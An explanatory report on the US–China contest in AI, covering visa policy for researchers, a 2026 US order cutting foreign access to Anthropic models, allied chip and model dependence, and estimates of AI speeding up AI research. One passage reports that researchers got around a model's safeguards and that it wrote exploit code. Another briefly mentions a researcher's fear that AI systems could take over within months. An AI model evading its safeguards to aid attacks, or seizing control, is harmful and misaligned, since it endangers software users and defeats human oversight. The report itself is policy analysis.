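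American companies hire many skilled foreigners on the H-1B visa, which has 85,000 new places a year. In 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026) reports that about 70 employers had paid the fee, for 85 applications, and that a federal judge ruled it illegal in June 2026. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a new fee of $103,265. In September, the administration renewed the blocked fee and further restricted the hiring of skilled foreigners, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026).

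The fee would hardly affect the richest labs. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about a thousand times the fee. The fee would be a bigger burden for start-ups. The proposed fee covers every application that counts towards the annual limit, so it would also apply to most foreign students who graduate from American universities and join a company. Universities are exempt from the limit.

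Rules aimed at China may matter more. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred some Chinese graduate students because of their links to institutions that work with China's military. According to the Carnegie Endowment, such restrictions and the jobs in China's AI industry are the two likely reasons more Chinese researchers stay at home. Sheehan and Zhuang also point to long visa delays and suspicion at work. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42% of Chinese university researchers in the United States felt racially profiled by the government.

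China has also been trying to recruit researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that a new visa for scientists and generous research grants have attracted few foreigners. China does better with its own citizens. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, and Liu's *The returnees* (2026) finds that a growing number of AI researchers are returning to China. So many Chinese researchers work in the United States that the number returning can grow even if only a small percentage leave.

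Beijing also makes it harder for researchers to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and according to other reports that spring, DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These limits keep know-how in China, but they could also deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning if they want to be able to leave again.

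Other allied countries hope to hire people whom the United States turns away. In 2025, the EU set aside €500 million over three years to attract scientists, the UK created a £54 million fund, and Canada announced C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers, as well as a faster immigration route for H-1B visa holders. These programmes cover all of science, and the EU's €500 million would pay for only five or six of the bonuses Altman described. Europe keeps only 60% of the AI researchers who take their first degrees there, while South Korea keeps 77%. But a researcher who chooses London or Toronto over Beijing still works in an allied country, and may well work for an American company there.

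### Would stricter screening help or hurt?

Labs can protect their methods by checking employees' backgrounds and limiting what each employee can see. Governments can also restrict access by nationality. When the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, the order also covered foreign employees.

Supporters of strict screening argue that one person can do enormous harm. A single Google engineer copied the company's chip secrets, and a spy who stays in a job for years never appears in statistics on people moving to China. Beijing can also pressure researchers through their relatives. Some of the harm is legal, since Yang Zhilin and others like him studied in America and broke no law by going home.

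Opponents reply that the United States would lose far more researchers by screening for nationality than by not screening. If about two fifths of leading researchers at American institutions are of Chinese origin and a tenth of those go to China over six years, the United States loses about 4% of its leading researchers. If it excluded everyone of Chinese origin, it would lose about 40%, and many would take what they know to Chinese labs. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) grants that limiting access may weaken China but regards openness as the main American advantage in the competition for talent. Ma wants Washington to lift the 2020 restrictions on graduate students.

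Even milder measures may discourage people who have done nothing wrong. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an extract from a report by the broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the know-how that people pick up by working together. The United States gains from this exchange too, because so many of its researchers trained in China. Supporters of screening would have a stronger case if the know-how flowed mainly from America to China.

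The two sides are partly arguing about different people. A frontier lab could protect its most valuable secrets by sharing them with only a few hundred carefully checked employees of any nationality, while universities and most companies stayed open to Chinese students. This would avoid turning away most of the talent. But a trusted employee could still resign and move to Beijing, and research inside the lab would slow because colleagues who can't share results repeat one another's work.

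### If AI takes over more of the research

Visa policy changes the supply of researchers slowly. IANS notes that many of the researchers in the 2025 data decided to come to America years ago, before the latest restrictions. A student who began a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2031, after Anthropic expects very powerful AI to arrive. If AGI arrives by 2030, most of the people who build it will be people who are already researchers, so the high American retention rate will matter more than the shrinking flow of students.

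Automated research could make the number of researchers matter even less. If AI systems did most of the work, a country could expand its research by adding chips, and China's larger supply of graduates would do less to offset America's larger supply of compute. But the few people who designed and directed those systems might become more valuable, and one who left for a Chinese lab could take the methods for automating research with them.

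## Do US allies share in the lead?

The case for an allied lead depends on the United States and its partners acting together. They rely on one another, but not equally. In June 2026, the US government ordered a halt to all foreign use of Anthropic's two best models, and every ally lost access the same day.

### Who needs whom?

American AI companies can't replace ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories or South Korean memory within a few years. They also want sites and electricity abroad for data centres. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. In return, the allies get Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and frontier models that none of them can build.

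The allies' leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped supplying the chipmakers that serve American companies, those chipmakers would still have their existing machines, and American data centres would still have their chips. ASML, which makes the machines, would immediately lose its best customers. The United States can withdraw an AI model within hours and lose some revenue. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and the Dutch have little backing from a common European chip policy. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe has less bargaining power without one.

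### The June order

Some allies felt left out even before June. In April, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that Glasswing at first admitted only Americans. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations.

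On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

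The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the order denied allies an ability they could still get from a Chinese model.

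In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman relays two other explanations for the order. One is the government's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The other is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If the second is true, an ally's access prompted the order.

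Britain had more reason than most countries to expect an exemption, because the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government spent the weekend lobbying for one. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, US officials thought any reversal would more likely apply to all countries.

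On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports. All of them were American. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also made four commitments:

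- to give the US government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards
- to tell it quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- to provide staff and compute for joint research
- to work towards a common security standard for the industry

None of these guarantees foreign customers anything. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

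### Protests at the G7 and NATO

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. The day before the meeting, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed America's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

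Macron argued to Washington that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Dean Ball had made a similar point in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). He said the order showed that the strategy behind the Trump administration's programme to promote AI exports was "no longer relevant" to the government's decision makers.

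The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks. The order was then withdrawn, which removed the most urgent reason for such a scheme.

NATO's members met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the dispute over US control to be discussed informally rather than in the formal sessions. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first, but her argument assumes that allies can get the models. The summit declaration said that members were "adopting powerful AI models" (Türkiye's Directorate of Communications, *NATO Summit of Heads of State and Government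 Declaration issued*).

### What access do allies have now?

The public in allied countries can again use nearly the same models as Americans can. Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5.2, is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards.

Access to the models best at hacking has been more selective. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and the government were still planning to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. The EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

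Access to unreleased models matters more to who has AGI first, and allies have very little of it. Britain's institute tests some American models before release, but the Trump administration at one point asked developers to stop sharing them. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times article *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This access lets the British examine a model but not use it across their economy or armed forces.

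The US will probably have a stronger reason to cut off allies' access as models improve. The June order followed the discovery of a fairly minor way around one model's safeguards. A model close to AGI would be far more dangerous if misused, and American officials could more easily justify withholding it from allies. Allies might therefore lose access just when an American lead became most valuable. That would be the opposite of the sharing Amodei proposed in his entente.

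### Cooperation on chipmaking tools

The American lead depends more on what allies refuse to sell to China than on which models they use. In early 2023, the United States persuaded the Netherlands, which already banned sales of EUV machines to China, to restrict more equipment, and persuaded Japan to add its own controls. Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands has required them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines since September 2023.

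The United States also has some power to compel its allies. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it can require an American licence for goods that foreign companies make with American technology. ASML is exposed to these rules because it makes its light sources in San Diego. When BIS extended the rules to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

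Some members of Congress would rather compel allies than persuade them, and have proposed bills that would apply American restrictions to toolmakers whose governments don't adopt matching ones. Supporters can point out that lithography is among the problems China will take longest to solve, so every imported machine helps China get around a serious obstacle. American toolmakers also lose sales to foreign competitors when they alone face a restriction.

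But compulsion would give ASML and Japanese companies a reason to remove American parts from their products. Washington is also asking them to give up Chinese customers after making it possible in January 2026 for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

The main attempt at voluntary coordination is Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. Its declaration covers frontier models as well as chips and minerals, and its signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" for all of this technology (published with Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Six months after the launch, the United States cut off every partner's access to Fable and Mythos.

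The declaration is just as loose about export controls. Members agree on the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government free to set its own. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists 24 countries as members, plus the EU and Taiwan. Critics he cites say the group is unfocused, centred on the United States, and wrong to leave out Canada and Mexico.

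In November, the United States and nine partners went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to the two companies that are hardest to replace, did not sign. Their absence may not mean much, since both already restrict exports to China, but the declaration does not bring Dutch and American rules on chipmaking tools closer together.

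### Could allies build their own models?

Many governments are trying to share in the lead. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them more control over the technology they use. The European Commission has announced plans for AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries. At the G7, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, urged democracies to build "the second most capable AI" as well as the first.

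A pooled project could probably afford enough chips to make a serious attempt. If several allies together bought 2% of the world's AI compute, about 450,000 H100-equivalents, the servers would cost about $8 billion at the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case. That is a little over 1% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Buildings and electricity would add to the cost, and the allies would have to keep buying chips every year to maintain their share.

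If the leading American company had 15 to 20% of world compute, the allied project would still be about ten to 15 months behind it, according to the simple model that converts compute into months. That estimate assumes the project learned new methods without delay and had a team as good as those in the leading labs. None of the allies now has such a team of its own. China's best released models are probably only five to eight months behind, so allied governments would spend billions on a model likely to be weaker than one they could download from China.

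However, the project would give them more security. Its chips would probably be American designs, so the US government could stop new deliveries, but it couldn't easily switch off chips already delivered. Allies could also use the same data centres to run open-weight models from any country. For a government worried mainly about a sudden cut-off, buying compute may therefore be more useful than training a national model.

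### Chinese models as a substitute

Froman writes that other countries must choose between American models that they could lose at any time and domestic models or open ones, which come largely from China. He says the Chinese models are a step behind and bring additional risks. But nobody can take back weights that a company has already downloaded.

The June order gave allies little immediate reason to switch to Chinese models. Allies kept access to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than any Chinese model available at the time. A ban on every recent American model would have been much more disruptive. Chinese models may also become a less reliable alternative if more developers follow Z.ai and Alibaba in withholding weights.

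American companies are adopting Chinese models too, even though their own government hasn't threatened to cut them off from American ones. The Republican chairs of two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a report of 20 November 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), these and other companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative.

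Their examples may not show that unreliable access to American AI drives allies towards China. If companies in San Francisco choose Chinese models because they are cheaper, companies in Paris or Seoul may well do the same, whatever the US government does. Better evidence of hedging would be a hospital system or defence ministry that paid more, or accepted a weaker model, to avoid depending on the United States.

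Using a Chinese model also affects the American lead less directly than selling China a lithography machine does. It takes revenue that American developers would use to buy chips and helps Chinese companies establish themselves abroad, but it doesn't give Chinese labs more compute.

### Will dependence hold the allies together?

One view is that allies may complain about American behaviour but have no better alternative. The EU's decision to sign the Pax Silica declaration in June, while the order still barred Europeans from Fable and Mythos, supports this view. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the agreement as a contribution to the EU's own technological sovereignty. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after Washington refused its request.

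If this view is right, allies will go on accepting American terms after future cut-offs. The Netherlands and Japan will tighten their controls on chipmaking tools when pressed, but only after bargaining over the details. National AI programmes will buy mostly American chips and serve local needs, without replacing the best American models. Their dependence on these models should grow as the models improve, because going without them will be a greater disadvantage.

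Others argue that unreliable access leads allies to protect themselves. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, compares the June order to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. The US government responded to the leaks with new safeguards and more openness, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. An executive at Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't".

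If this view is right, governments will move their most important services to models they can run themselves, even if those models are somewhat worse. They will also keep funding domestic AI after memories of June fade. The Netherlands or Japan might demand guaranteed access to American models in return for tighter controls on chipmaking tools. A second cut-off would speed up all of these changes.

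The Snowden case supports both views. Europeans remained suspicious and went to court, yet American companies still dominate cloud computing in Europe 13 years later. Since June, the allies have likewise put new money into independence while making new agreements with Washington. For the next few years, dependence is likely to hold the supply chain together, because no ally has a substitute ready and the countries that make chips and tools have the most to lose from a break.

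That would help the United States stay ahead of China, but it would not give the allies a secure share in the lead. If an American company reached AGI soon, the US government could decide which allies could use it, and the allies' own projects would probably be at least a year away from matching it.

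## Would AI that does AI research widen the lead or close it?

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. If this continues, the leading American company could pull far ahead of Chinese labs in ability even if its lead in months stays the same. But Chinese labs can automate their research too, partly by using American models.

### How the feedback loop works

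To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run experiments, look for errors, and add whatever works to the next large training run. A better model can do more of these steps or do them faster, so the next improvement arrives sooner and makes the model better at research again. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement, although people still direct the process for now.

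Speeding up one step of AI research speeds up the whole process by less, and the steps that AI can't yet do soon take up most of the time. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and three deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so research goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

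### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

The most detailed figures from inside a company are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026. In October, the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

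Researchers are using agents much more. In an earlier instalment from September, OpenAI reported that its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in August, and $2,400 a day according to the November figures.

None of this shows that OpenAI's research as a whole has doubled in speed. A person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning. Researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had more chips by then. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks with an unclear outcome.

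Anthropic let outside investigators from METR work at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

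The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that guess is right, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the roughly 90% increase, or 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7).

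Other analyses of the same scores give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

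Still, METR's access makes this better evidence than earlier attempts. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. The new result also surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

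Anthropic recently told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

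The models remain much weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgement is also harder to train, because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

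Comparable figures for Google and Chinese labs are hard to find. Google's parent company says AI generates half of Google's new code, but that doesn't show how much faster its research has become. According to thezvi, Moonshot says Kimi K3 converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. That is close to the usual threefold yearly gain from better methods. It's only one company's figure, but it gives no sign that automation has sped up Moonshot's research.

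### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose again that Alder is six months ahead of Birch and that both labs improve at the same steady pace. An "ordinary month" is the progress either lab makes in a month at this pace. On 1 January 2030, Alder builds a model that is good enough at research to double Alder's pace. Birch is six ordinary months short of that threshold, so it gets there on 1 July. By then, Alder has made another 12 ordinary months of progress.

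The gap in ability has doubled, from six months of ordinary progress to 12. But Birch now also moves at double pace, so it will reach Alder's present level in six months, and the lead in calendar time is unchanged. The lead stays at six months at any pace, as long as Birch follows the same path six months later. At ten times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

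Birch might not follow the same path, though. If it has less compute for experiments, its AI researchers will speed up its progress less. If it can copy Alder's methods, it may go faster than Alder. It could also use Alder's model for research once Alder releases it. For each case, the table shows where the two labs would be on 1 July 2031, a year after Birch reaches the threshold in the original example.

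| What happens to Birch | Gap in ordinary months | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the threshold, as Alder did | 12 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Has less compute and speeds up only 1.5-fold | 18 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Copies Alder's methods and speeds up 2.5-fold | 6 | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| Doubles its pace on 1 April 2030 using Alder's released model | 9 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |

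The usual backward-looking estimates would miss the start of such an acceleration. Between January and July 2030, Birch is still reaching levels that Alder reached before it sped up, so the backward-looking gap stays at six months while the gap in ability doubles. Tracking the gap in test scores as well as the gap in months would therefore make it easier to see whether the Americans are pulling away.

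So far, released models don't show a widening lead. From DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, China's best score on the ECI rose by 10.8 points, while the best American score rose by 9.4. Chinese labs kept up during most of the period in which METR thinks Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace.

The example also makes acceleration look easier than it is, because it speeds up all progress at once. Better AI researchers improve methods, but they don't make chips arrive much sooner. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling that pace means 144-fold growth a year, because the 12-fold gain has to happen twice. With compute still growing fourfold, methods would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold. The size of that jump is one reason to be cautious about METR's estimate, although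 an index of test scores doesn't have to rise in step with effective compute.

### Could progress run away?

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a summary of a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months. The research group Forethought has studied the most extreme version of this acceleration, a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates even without more chips.

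Whether this happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *q* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*q* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *q* is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 2.8 months and the one after that takes two, so progress keeps accelerating until it hits some limit. If *q* is 1, every doubling takes four months. If *q* is 0.5, the second takes eight months and the third takes 16, so progress keeps slowing. Forethought's central estimate of *q* in 2025 was slightly above 1, with a wide range on either side. It gave a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less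 than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates this idea. A fictional American company automates its coding early in 2027 and then its research. By September, its AI researchers make a year's worth of progress in methods every week. China steals the weights of one of the company's models but still trails by about two months. Going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

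In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July, before METR's assessment changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI already speeds up research as much as the scenario projected for five months later. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than give it up. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

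Such a large change in three months shows how much these forecasts depend on a few numbers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had adopted a method that starts with how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Because the speed-up is still below two, a small error in estimating it changes the remainder a lot. If AI makes work 1.3 times as fast, the remainder is 0.3, but if it makes work 1.7 times as fast, the remainder is 0.7, more than twice as large.

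Sceptics also expect slower progress because experiments need chips, however many AI researchers a company has. In the ten-week project, experiments take three weeks, so even instant thinking and coding would make research only 3.3 times as fast. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers would choose more informative experiments and run smaller ones. Smaller experiments would work less well for methods that, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale.

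Part of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes some of it to reinforcement learning, which could grow very quickly because it started with a small share of compute. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can't grow faster than total compute. The analysis therefore predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's finding that Anthropic was still moving at double speed in October is evidence against an early slowdown, but one could still come by the end of 2027.

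Security problems can also interrupt the loop. After the July breach of its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. More capable agents would need tighter restrictions, which could slow the research that depends on those agents.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worries that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If that happened, no country would benefit from having been ahead.

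### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought has also asked whether a country with a lead in AI could end up with most of the world's economic output without conquering anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that stays a fixed number of years behind always produces the same fraction of the leader's output. But if AI and robots make each doubling of the economy faster than the last, that fraction shrinks even if the lag stays the same.

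Suppose a leader's economy doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then 3, then 1.5, and a follower takes the same path six months later. When the leader finishes its second doubling, its economy is twice the size of the follower's. Four and a half months later, it's nearly five times as large as the follower's.

Economic growth is much harder to accelerate than software progress because it requires factories, mines and power stations. The United States also depends on its allies for the chips this growth would require, and those allies could demand a share of the gains. A rival could buy or copy the new technology, or turn to sabotage if it feared being left behind. A country might therefore gain a very large lead in software long before it had one in production.

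### What decides who gains

A lead matters more the shorter the intelligence explosion is. If an American company took a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence, as in *AI 2027*, a Chinese lab five to eight months behind would automate its coding roughly halfway through that year. If it took two months, the American company would have superintelligence before the Chinese lab had automated its coding. If it took five years, China would have time to copy methods and build more chips.

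The US advantage in compute would probably matter more as AI research becomes automated, because chips would then run both the researchers and their experiments. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to turn into an advantage in methods, and then into a durable lead in AI. With the same model as the United States, China could now run about a fifth as many AI researchers, each with as much compute for experiments as a US one. If *q* is above 1, the country with more AI researchers would also speed up sooner, and its lead in months would grow.

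But followers don't have to build their own research tools first. They can use American ones, as Alibaba has reportedly done with Claude. Chinese labs' own models are useful too. If those are five to eight months behind, they are roughly as good as American models were from April to July, when OpenAI's agents could probably do between a quarter and a half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Chinese models may do worse than that, since they have been weakest at long tasks.

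A Chinese lab could afford to give its researchers as much AI as the median researcher at OpenAI uses. For 200 researchers, that would cost about $120 million a year at the prices customers pay. Getting the chips to run that much AI would be harder, especially under the November rule on remote access.

Secrecy would also become more valuable. In the simple model that converts compute into months, learning new methods six months late adds less than three months to China's gap at the old pace of progress and more than four at twice that pace. Doubling the pace also cuts the value of America's fivefold compute advantage from about eight months to about four, although each of those months would contain twice as much progress. That result assumes that compute doesn't help labs find methods faster. If Anthropic is right that it does, chips would keep more of their value.

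### Models the public can't see

Comparisons of released models may miss the start of an acceleration, because outsiders normally see companies' most capable internal models only after a delay of months, if at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to such models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Anthropic's internal models suggest that its progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the public models could conclude that there was a single jump with Mythos and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that hard to believe. The evidence for acceleration therefore comes largely from models that competitors and governments can't test.

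Comparisons of released models could considerably understate the lead. If a company doing research at twice the usual speed keeps its best model to itself for three months, the comparison misses what would normally be six months of progress. Companies can also use far more compute on a hard research problem than a customer would pay for, so they may get more out of their models than customers do, even after release. Chinese labs also hold models back, but if their research has sped up less, the same delay hides less progress.

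Keeping the best research model private would also prevent followers from using it. In the example, Birch would lag by six months instead of four and a half if Alder never released the model. But a competitor in the same country might release a similar model anyway. At least three American companies are close to the frontier, and each has a commercial reason to sell a model that they might, as a group, prefer to keep from China.

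## How might China's response, or an agreement to slow down, change the contest?

If the United States leads, China could try to build better models, or it could use trade, force or sabotage to hold the United States back. The two countries could also agree to slow down. How likely each of these is depends partly on whether China is trying to reach AGI at all.

### Does China want AGI?

China's main AI policies aim to spread the technology through the economy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the government's AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and China's top economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

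Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He fears that the story could come true if Beijing starts to believe it. Some of those who told it had a financial interest in it. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Transformer reports that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

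But the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. Some official documents mention it too. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so this may be a weaker commitment than it seems. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI will need a body.

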